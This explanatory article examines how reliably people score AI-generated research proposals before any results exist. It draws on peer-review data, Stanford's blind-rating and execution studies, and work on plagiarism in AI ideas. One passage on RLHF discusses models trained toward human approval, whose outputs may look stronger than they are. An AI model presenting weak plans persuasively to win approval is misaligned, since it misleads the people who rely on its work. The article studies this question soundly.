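# How people judge AI-generated plans and ideas they cannot verify

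## The problem of judging a plan before its results exist

Judging an AI-generated plan means deciding whether it is worth the time and money to carry out, before any results exist. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write research ideas, business proposals and strategies in minutes, but carrying one out can take months or years. The people who approve such plans therefore score them on the results they expect, and most researchers on the subject study how far those scores can be trusted.

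Suppose a research manager has ten proposals written by an AI system and one team to test them. Each proposal would occupy the team for three months. That is realistic, since *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) gave researchers three months to carry out ideas of deliberately modest scope, and the work took 103 hours on average. Testing all ten would take two and a half years, so the manager reads them in an afternoon, scores each out of ten and funds the two with the highest scores. In six months she will know how those two turned out, but she will know no more about the other eight than she does today.

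### Work that a machine can check

Judging a mathematical proof is very different from judging a plan. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Rubinstein (2026) writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so explicitly that a computer can check every step.

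The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, which nobody was going to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities still certified it as correct within about a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several separately written checking programs accept the proof. According to Sutherland's (2026) log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one of these programs took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80.

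Even when Lean checks a proof, a person still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such announcements, gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement still compiles, and only a proof of it would fail. The post also reports that of 290 theorems OpenAI had recently released with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Checking the statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

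Mathematicians could trust the result well before they could explain it, because nobody needed to understand the proof to check it by machine. Rubinstein's own machine checks finished without an error on 21 November. The next day, his guide for human readers was a 265-page working draft that still relied on thirteen hypotheses whose proofs he had not written out.

Software can check the arithmetic in a proposal's budget or run a piece of code in its appendix, but it cannot check whether the method the manager is paying for will work.

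### Why nobody can verify the plan yet

People may be unable to verify a plan because its result lies in the future, because testing it costs too much, or because they lack the knowledge to tell whether it is sound. It helps to distinguish these obstacles because money can remove only some of them.

A company weighing a five-year strategy for a new market cannot find out in advance whether it will work, however much it spends, because its customers and competitors have not acted yet. The manager, by contrast, could find out whether any one proposal works by spending three months on it, and a pilot (a small trial before the full commitment) might tell her something in a week. But she does not have time to test all ten thoroughly. Missing knowledge is often the easiest problem to fix. If she trained as a statistician and a proposal depends on protein chemistry, a chemist she works with may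 see in a minute that the reaction will not run. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, where the checking programs made up for knowledge that almost nobody had.

The obstacles occur together in practice, and expertise removes only one of them. A specialist who scored ideas for Si and colleagues said the outcome of an AI-written idea was "pretty hard to predict" because everything depended on how the experiments went.

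### Agreement between judges and success at prediction

*Rated quality* is the score a judge gives a plan before anyone carries it out. *Realised quality* is how good the plan proves to be once it is carried out, which researchers measure by the results themselves or by asking judges who can see the results. The manager wants to know the plan's realised quality but has only its rated quality.

A judge's scores can be good in two senses. *Reliability* is how closely different judges, or the same judge on two occasions, agree on a score. *Predictive validity* is the correlation between those scores and how well the plans turn out. The two are easy to confuse because a panel can measure reliability on the day of judging, but can't measure predictive validity until the outcomes are known.

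Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two columns of figures move together. It is 1 when high figures in one column go with high figures in the other along an exact straight line, −1 when high goes with low in the same exact way, and near 0 when there is no such tendency. For columns *x* and *y* the formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

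where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the two columns. The top line grows when a plan that is above average in one column is also above average in the other, and shrinks when the two disagree. The bottom line only puts the answer on the scale from −1 to 1.

Here are five invented plans. Two judges score each one out of ten, and then somebody carries out all five.

| Plan | Length in pages | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Realised quality |
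|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

All three columns of scores average 6. Judge 1's scores differ from that average by +3, +2, 0, −2 and −3, and Judge 2's by +2, +3, 0, −1 and −4. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 6 + 6 + 0 + 2 + 12 = 26. The squared differences sum to 26 for Judge 1 and 30 for Judge 2. Dividing 26 by √(26 × 30), or about 27.9, gives a correlation of 0.93 between the judges, which most panels would consider very good agreement.

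Realised quality differs from its average by −3, −2, +2, 0 and +3. Multiplying these differences by Judge 1's and adding the products gives −22, and dividing by the denominator of 26 gives a correlation of −0.85. The correlation for Judge 2 is −0.86. The judges agree closely, but both are wrong. A manager who followed them would have funded A and B, the two worst plans. Both judges ranked E, the best of the five, last.

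The page counts suggest that both judges rewarded length, since each judge's scores correlate with it at above 0.9. Adding a third judge with the same habit would make the panel look more reliable without correcting the error, because averaging cancels the errors judges make independently but not the ones they share. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives a similar example of two conference committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but incorrect.

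If two judges hardly agree, at most one of them can be accurately predicting how well plans turn out. Reliability, the extent to which judges agree, is therefore necessary for good prediction but does not guarantee it.

### What happened with real reviewers

Cortes and Lawrence also studied real committees. As chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning meeting, they had two committees separately review the same papers, 166 of which completed the process. The committees' scores correlated at 0.55, and each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. After correcting the scores for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence found that roughly half of the remaining variation was opinion peculiar to a single reviewer.

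Seven years later they compared the scores with the logarithm of citation counts, so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citation impact was 0.051, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

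The 0.051 correlation probably understates how well the reviewers judged the papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes it to restricted range, since accepted papers mostly have high scores and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation with citations. Citations are also a rough measure of a paper's worth, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, and the conference did not design its quality score to forecast them. Still, these reviewers were judging finished papers, with the experiments done. A person scoring a proposal has less to go on, so the task is probably no easier.

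Restricted range is also a practical problem for the manager. She sees outcomes only for the proposals she funds, which are the ones she scored highly, so she can learn little from her track record about whether her scores work. Cortes and Lawrence could find the rejected conference papers because they appeared elsewhere, but a rejected proposal usually produces no results to look up.

It also matters what a score measures. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an idea's novelty (how it differs from existing work) from its feasibility (whether someone can carry out the steps) and its value (how important the contribution would be). The paper cites MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research competitions in which AI agents implement their own methods. Ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with its measured effectiveness.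 Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not make the novelty ratings inaccurate, because a method can be new and not work, but a manager would be mistaken to use them to predict success.

### Presentation, and the systems that write the plans

Length in the invented table is an example of *surface persuasiveness*, meaning features of a text that raise its rating without raising the plan's chance of working. Fluency and a confident tone may be others. It is harder to show that a feature doesn't raise the plan's chance of working than to show that it raises the rating. In the NeurIPS data, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted an accepted paper's citations better than any other score (0.25), including their answers to a direct question about potential impact (0.16). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers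 also attract more citations. If so, clarity was a useful signal. It may be less useful when a language model writes the text, since the model can write clearly about a weak idea as easily as about a strong one, but that is an untested guess.

In *blind rating*, judges are not told whether a person or an AI wrote the plan. This removes their prejudice for or against machines, but the style of the text can still influence the score, whether or not they guess the author. Some studies therefore also rewrite all the proposals in a common style before they are rated. Zhang and colleagues treat blinding and this style normalisation together as controls on presentation.

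How developers build these systems is a reason to take presentation seriously. A *language model* learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for the further training that turns it into something that answers questions. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any text to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. This procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model standing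 in for them, rate highly.

When answers can be checked, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. When nobody has seen a plan's result, they mostly have to rely on people's approval. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF a proxy at best. As an example, he notes that RLHF tends to make answers longer, because longer answers can seem more thorough or even more trustworthy to people who are judging quickly. A manager who has one afternoon to review ten proposals also has to judge quickly. Experiments are needed to test whether training on approval goes further and makes weak plans look strong.

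### What the evidence has to settle

Suppose the manager adds ten proposals by human researchers to her pile and scores the AI's proposals higher. She may have noticed a real difference between them, or she may be in the same position as the two judges in the table. She would need answers to three questions to tell which.

The easiest question to answer is whether people rate AI plans higher than human ones. Answering it requires competent judges who don't know which plans are AI-generated, and human plans written by people who had a fair chance to do well.

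To find out whether AI plans turn out better than human ones, researchers have to carry out plans of both kinds. They have to choose the plans at random rather than by score, because otherwise they would see only how the favourites turned out, as a manager does. This is expensive, which is why there is far more evidence about ratings than about results.

Judges can overrate even a plainly written plan because they assume its experiments will succeed. A gap between ratings and results therefore does not by itself prove that presentation raised the ratings. To show that it did, a researcher has to change the wording without changing the plan and see whether the score changes.

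## Having experts rate research ideas blind

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) spent a year collecting ideas from people and from an AI system and paying specialists to score them without knowing who wrote them. The specialists rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones and about equal on most other scores. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that this lead disappeared when experts carried out the ideas, and mentions no repeat of either test on newer models.

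### How the comparison worked

Si and his co-authors recruited researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. They advertised in a Slack channel with 1,426 members, on Twitter and at conferences. Everyone they accepted had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Of the 104 people who took part, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them; 24 did both, but none reviewed their own idea. Writers had ten days and received $300, plus $1,000 for each of the five best-scoring ideas. Reviewers received $25 per review.

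All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions. Prompting experiments need little hardware, which made it practical to carry out the ideas later. The seven topics were bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer picked a topic and the AI system produced an idea on the same one, so neither side could gain by choosing more fashionable subjects. Both sides filled in the same template, with sections for a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan.

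The AI system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. It retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, deleted near-duplicates and expanded the rest into full proposals. It then ranked the proposals in a five-round tournament, comparing them in pairs and giving a point to the one it judged better. To check this ranking method, Si and colleagues gave the model pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it identified the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

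Reviewers saw ideas from three groups of 49 ideas each. People wrote the first group, and the second contained the AI system's own top-ranked ideas. Si picked the third by hand from all the system's ideas, and 17 of his picks were also in the second group.

Before the review, a language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and Si checked that each human idea kept its content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. Two to four reviewers then scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five questions, spending about half an hour on each review.

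### What the reviewers preferred

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the review form, a novelty score of 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work but not by enough for a new paper, and 6 meant that it probably differed by enough. The average human idea scored just below 5, and the average AI idea scored between 5 and 6. Individual novelty scores typically differed from the average by about 1.8 points (the standard deviation), so many human ideas still scored higher than many AI ideas despite the 0.8-point gap between the averages. For the overall score, 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold of a major conference, and all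 three groups averaged below 6.

Si and colleagues tested whether a gap of 0.8 could be luck in three ways, which differ in what they count as an independent observation. The first counted every review separately, which gives the most data, but two reviews of the same idea are not really independent. The second averaged the reviews of each idea, which left 49 observations per group and a novelty gap of 0.76. The third took the 70 reviewers who had scored both human ideas and the AI's own picks and compared each reviewer's two averages. This removes the effect of harsh and lenient reviewers, and the gap was 0.94. The novelty lead was statistically significant in all three tests, meaning that a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. They also corrected for having compared several groups.

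The other scores are less clear. The AI's own picks scored significantly higher on excitement when the authors treated each review or each reviewer as one data point, but not when they treated each idea as one. The difference in feasibility was never significant, although the authors say that their study was too small to rule out a modest drop. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas significantly better overall only when Si, a human expert, had picked them, and then in only two of the three tests.

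### One idea each against the pick of thousands

Each human writer submitted one idea. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of theirs after joining the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, so it was fairly ordinary by their own standards. The AI's ideas were selected from 4,000 per topic. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a comparison of two particular ways of generating and selecting ideas, and they ask researchers to report how many ideas each side produced and how it chose among them.

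Only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas remained after the researchers removed duplicates. To find these, they converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two ideas as the same if their similarity was above 0.8, where identical texts score 1. The system repeated itself more and more as it went on, so generating another 4,000 would have added few new ideas.

Even 200 may be an overcount of the distinct ideas. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both ask a model to consider several answers at once and attach a weight to each. Their similarity was 0.77, low enough that they would count as two distinct ideas.

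The AI system still had about 200 candidates for an average of seven places per topic, while each person had one candidate for one place. This is an unfair test of whether a typical AI idea is more novel than a typical human one, but a reasonable test of what the research manager would find in her pile, since she can ask an AI system for thousands of ideas and discard most of them. The AI's picks were not the best available either, because Si's hand-picked set scored higher on all five questions.

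### How far reviewers agreed

Reviewers often disagreed about the same idea. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judge they tried matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024, both machine learning conferences. The researchers think ideas are harder to agree on because there are no results to look at.

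Reviewers don't always agree much about finished papers either. Bao, Wu and colleagues examined 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), and found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. Their comparisons included papers of similar quality, which are harder to tell apart than papers from the top and bottom quarters.

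In November 2026, Yu, Zou and colleagues re-analysed the Stanford ratings in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* to get a human standard for their own AI judges. They used 228 ratings, covering the 49 human ideas and the AI's own 49 picks. They split each idea's reviewers into two halves and correlated the two halves' rankings of the ideas. The average correlation for novelty was 0.262.

That figure understates the reliability of the full panel, because each half usually contained one reviewer. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates what the correlation would be between two panels of the full size:

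$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{2 \times 0.262}{1.262} \approx 0.415$$

The 95% interval around 0.415 runs from 0.113 (close to no agreement) to 0.605 (moderate agreement). For feasibility, the adjusted figure is 0.219 and its interval includes zero. Yu and colleagues call the adjustment approximate because the ideas had different numbers of reviewers and the formula was not designed for rank correlations.

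Scores this noisy can still support a conclusion about a whole group. If 0.262 is roughly the share of the variation in single reviews that comes from the ideas themselves, the average of two reviews is typically off by about 1.1 points, which is more than the gap between AI and human ideas. Averaging over 49 ideas cancels most of this error and reduces the uncertainty in the gap to about 0.27 points. A manager with two reviewers per proposal can therefore learn something about AI proposals in general, but a one-point difference between two proposals is weak evidence that one is better.

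### What sways a scientist's score

Averaging does not remove preferences that reviewers share. Bao and colleagues looked for such preferences by inviting scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI hypotheses based on their own papers. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle and background but not its answer, and 26 models proposed hypotheses from that material. Each scientist received five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how favourably they would consider adopting it. After removing careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

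When a scientist in the survey rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher, other things being equal. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. The survey cannot show whether scientists prefer AI ideas to human ones, because a model generated every hypothesis.

Scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own. For every extra 0.1 of similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, they rated a hypothesis about 0.34 points more probable and 0.23 more feasible, but 0.32 less novel. They were more willing to adopt a more similar hypothesis even after the analysis accounted for those three ratings.

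This could reflect either vanity or knowledge. The authors had already studied the question, and a hypothesis close to one their data supported may be more likely to be true. The survey did not test the hypotheses, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

The Stanford reviewers seem to have had different priorities. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. One likely reason is that the Stanford form defined the overall score by whether a major conference would accept the idea, while Bao and colleagues asked scientists about adopting it. People may admire a risky idea in someone else's proposal but not want to spend a year on it themselves. The manager's decision is closer to adoption, since her team would have to do the work.

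The choice of panel also matters. Scientists with more citations were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses, especially in social science, although they didn't rate the hypotheses' quality any lower. A senior panel might therefore turn down ideas that it rates as highly as a junior panel would.

### What "novel" means to a rater

The Stanford form defined a novel idea as creative and different from existing work. Reviewers can't compare an idea with all existing work, so they compare it with what they remember and what they can find in half an hour. The form encouraged them to search online, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an earlier paper as evidence that an idea was not new. An existing method can still pass as new if the proposal describes it in unfamiliar words.

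In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals from a reduced version of the Stanford system, four were examples that the Stanford team had published, and ten were papers by another system, The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a significant part came from two or three earlier papers without credit. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors to ask whether they agreed.

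The earlier authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. Including cases where nobody could be reached raises this to 36%. Two of the four published Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. The Stanford reviewers gave one of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an average overall score of 6. It matched a 2023 paper, *Generating with Confidence*, at every step, but used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

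Software was not much help in detecting plagiarism. The Stanford system already searched for similar papers and discarded proposals that matched them, but this removed only about 1%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the confirmed sources.

Gupta and Pruthi call this plagiarism. A model that arrived at an old method without copying it would leave much the same evidence, but the manager's team would waste three months either way. A more serious limitation is that the experts examined no human proposals. The experts were also told to presume copying, which may have made them see more of it. In four cases the earlier authors lowered a score by two points or more, and the 24% already includes these corrections. The figure shows that blind reviewers can miss heavy borrowing in AI ideas, but not that AI ideas borrow more than human ones. Stanford reviewers complained that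 some human ideas were also small changes to known techniques.

### Ideas that look new one at a time

An idea can also be new relative to the literature but still resemble other ideas from the same system. A reviewer who scores three or four proposals is unlikely to notice. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this resemblance by comparing large sets of ideas instead of rating them individually. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier studies that the paper seemed to build on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. Then they used one of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, to sort the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

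The AI ideas often proposed combining existing work. Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of them started from the claim that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Merging or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas and 5.1% of human ones. People more often proposed replacing one faulty component or separating two mechanisms that earlier work had confused.

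The set-up may explain some of this. The models were given a handful of papers and told to look for gaps across them, which encourages answers that combine the papers. However, the preference remained when Chen and colleagues tried other prompts. The human ideas also came from published papers, so they had survived experiments and peer review, while the AI ideas were first attempts.

It is less clear whether models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. Chen and colleagues switched on reasoning in two models, and both produced an even narrower mix of ideas. In one of them, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Bao and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models covered a wider range of hypotheses than other models. They compared different models by the meaning of their text, while Chen and colleagues compared each model with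 and without reasoning by the type of idea it produced. A model could plausibly cover more subjects while treating them all in the same way.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found a similar pattern in social science. It compared theories about gender and race inequality from 25 models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars. Raters who didn't know the source gave the AI theories higher marks for quality, but the human theories were more diverse. The AI theories were also more elaborate, with more variables and more links between them, and raters may have rewarded that.

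Similarity among proposals hardly matters to a manager who plans to fund only one, but if she funds two that rest on the same assumption, both may fail for the same reason.

### Choices that tilt a comparison

If the manager wants to run her own blind comparison, she first has to decide which ideas her researchers will submit. Asking each of them for one idea in ten days would probably understate what they can do. Comparing AI ideas with accepted conference papers, as the Stanford team also planned to do, would favor the researchers, because those papers have already passed review. It would be fairer to let each researcher submit several ideas and have the same people choose the finalists from both the researchers' ideas and the AI's.

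Proposals can differ in length even when they share a template and style. In the Stanford study, the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, which helps the AI if length impresses reviewers. A word limit would remove that advantage, but might also remove the experimental detail reviewers need to judge feasibility.

The manager should also decide which score matters before she sees any of them. In the Stanford study, experts rated the AI's ideas higher on novelty and people's ideas slightly higher on feasibility. If she wants to know which proposals are worth three months of work, the closest of the five scores is expected effectiveness, on which the AI's and people's ideas did not differ significantly.

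Reviewers who do little searching for earlier work will overrate whichever side, human or AI, hides its borrowing better. Telling them to presume copying could make them underrate original proposals, so they should do the same search for every proposal without knowing who wrote it. Showing each reviewer many proposals from both sides would make repetition easier to spot, but it would also make it easier to learn the AI's patterns and guess which proposals it wrote.

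Finally, she needs enough reviewers. If single reviews correlate at about 0.26, then by the Spearman–Brown formula she would need around eleven reviewers per idea to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common rule of thumb. At Stanford's rates that would cost $275 an idea, almost as much as paying someone to write it. With only two reviewers per idea, random disagreement would not favour either side, but it could hide a real difference. She might then take an inconclusive result as evidence that the two sides were equally good.

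## Carrying out the ideas and judging them again

Si and colleagues tested whether the AI ideas deserved their higher ratings by paying 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones from the first study. Specialists then judged the finished projects. The AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores and ended slightly lower, although that final difference could be due to chance.

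### How the execution study worked

Each researcher named the topics they could work on. Si and his co-authors then gave them a random idea from those topics, so that nobody could choose the idea that looked best, and did not reveal who had written it. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and they could publish the work as their own.

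Of the 66 people who began, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. One had received an idea so vague that carrying it out meant inventing part of the method, so the authors ended that project. Participants could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the method, and the authors checked every change.

A new panel of 58 specialists then wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project, and spent about 52 minutes on each review. They read the paper and the code without knowing whether a human or an AI had produced the idea. At the end of the form, they saw an outline of the original idea and rated how closely the project had followed it. These ratings averaged 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both, so it is unlikely that one side's ideas were carried out less well. The people carrying out AI ideas spent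 less time on them (94 hours on average, against 113 for human ideas) but knew their topics slightly better.

### How the scores changed

The *ideation-execution gap* is the change in an idea's score from the proposal to the finished project. The effectiveness score shows this gap most directly, because the first panel predicted how well each method would work and the second judged how well it had worked.

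The AI ideas' score fell 1.88 points, from 6.003 to 4.125, while the human ideas' score fell 0.05, from 4.833 to 4.782. The AI ideas led by 1.17 points before anyone ran an experiment and trailed by 0.66 afterwards.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
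| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Neither group did well. On the second panel's form, an effectiveness score of 3 meant that a method did about as well as existing ones, and 5 meant mixed results. An overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major conference. The two groups' scores also overlapped a lot. Among eight projects picked at random for full publication, the best was a human idea with an overall score of 5.3, and the next was an AI idea with 5.0.

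The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. However, the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly on any of the four when Si and colleagues counted each idea as one data point (for effectiveness, p = 0.27 after correcting for several comparisons). When they counted each review separately, which is the less cautious test, human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. They had registered in advance the prediction that the final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that their data cannot confirm it.

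The falls differ significantly even though the final scores do not. The difference between the falls is 1.83 points (the early lead of 1.17 plus the later deficit of 0.66), which is easier to tell from zero than the 0.66-point difference in final scores. Si and colleagues also argue that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas. That helps only if the same ideas tend to score well both times, and this study found hardly any such tendency.

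The first panel scored the AI ideas higher than the human ones, and the results did not support that lead, but nobody has shown that the AI ideas were worse. The final scores are too uncertain to justify favouring human proposals, as a manager who read only the abstract might start to do. But they are a reason for her to stop treating a higher score for an AI proposal as a forecast of better results.

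### Did the researchers change the ideas?

One possible explanation is that the AI ideas were good but the researchers carried them out poorly. The researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, all to experimental details. Some changes were unavoidable. For example, one AI proposal called for a dataset that did not exist, so the researcher had to drop the dataset.

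A change to an experiment can lower a new method's effectiveness score if it makes the existing methods harder to beat, since reviewers judge the new method against them. Researchers changed those comparisons six times across the 19 human ideas and four times across the 24 AI ideas, so this would have lowered the human ideas' scores more. They changed the measure of success more often for AI ideas, 13 times compared with five for human ideas, and it is hard to tell whether that raised or lowered the scores.

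The clearest difference was that six AI proposals, and no human ones, called for people to evaluate the method's output. In all six cases, the researchers replaced those people with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", involved recruiting native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer in the first panel thought this analysis could be a major contribution. The finished project used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer in the second panel complained that the results were hard to trust without human evaluation.

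When Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without the six ideas, the remaining AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by an average of 1.92 points instead of 1.88, so the six had fallen slightly less than the rest. Dropped evaluations therefore do not explain the gap. They do show how reviewers can give a proposal credit for work that nobody will pay for. The manager can check for this by estimating the cost of each experiment before she scores the plan.

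### Did the reviewers assume success?

Many of the reviewers who scored the proposals assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting" would be exciting enough to publish if it brought significant improvements. Nearly all the reviewers of finished projects discussed the actual results and often based their scores on them. One gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which the proposal reviewers had rarely mentioned.

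This explains why scores might fall, but not why effectiveness scores fell only for the AI ideas. The first panel read both kinds of proposal, so if its members had assumed every idea would succeed, they would have overrated the human ideas too. But their average forecast for those was almost exactly right, so they must have been more optimistic about the AI ideas, perhaps because those proposals promised more. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject, but they compared the two stages rather than the two kinds of idea, so we can't tell from their tally whether that is the reason.

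The fall in novelty scores is even harder to explain this way, because a method does not become less new when it fails. AI ideas lost 1.05 points and human ideas lost 0.01. Reviewers may have marked down everything about a disappointing project. The changes in novelty and effectiveness were indeed correlated, at 0.43. Or the second panel may have recognised old methods more easily once someone had built them. The borrowing that Gupta and Pruthi found in some of the Stanford AI ideas may be easier to see in working code than in a proposal full of new terms.

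### Regression to the mean

Some of the fall would have happened even if nobody had run an experiment. Every score is partly luck, because a proposal may happen to get generous reviewers. If a group of proposals scores unusually high, some of that is probably good luck, and a fresh panel will tend to score the group closer to the average. This is *regression to the mean*. For a single proposal the expected second score is

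$$\text{expected second score} = \text{average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{first score} - \text{average})$$

The Stanford novelty ratings had an estimated reliability of about 0.415 (see the previous section). If one panel rated a proposal 3 points above average for novelty, a second panel of the same size would therefore be expected to rate it only about 1.2 points above.

Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, but the ideas that people carried out were not typical of the full pool. The 24 AI ideas carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 of the AI's own picks and 5.57 for the 49 that Si picked by hand. The 19 human ideas carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49 human ideas. The AI ideas therefore led by 1.17 points among those carried out, while the AI's own picks led by only 0.38 points in the full pool.

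If these departures from the pool were entirely luck, a second panel reading the same proposals would have scored the AI ideas at about 5.48, a fall of 0.52, and the human ideas at about 5.10, a rise of 0.27. Together, these changes would account for 0.79 of the 1.83-point difference between the two falls, or 43%. The same calculation would account for 10% of the difference in novelty, 34% in excitement and 48% in the overall score.

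These shares are rough and probably too high. Part of the departure may reflect real differences between topics, since a third of the AI ideas that people carried out concerned bias or safety, compared with under a fifth of the full pool. Regression to the mean made the gap look larger than it would have in a more typical sample, but it leaves more than half of the difference on every score unexplained.

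The AI system selected its ideas from thousands before any reviewer had scored them. Chance errors in the reviewers' scores therefore did not affect its selection, so the selection adds no further regression here. The manager, however, uses the same scores to choose proposals and to predict how well they will do. She should expect the two she funds to do worse than their scores suggest, even if she has no bias towards AI.

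### Could persuasive wording explain the rest?

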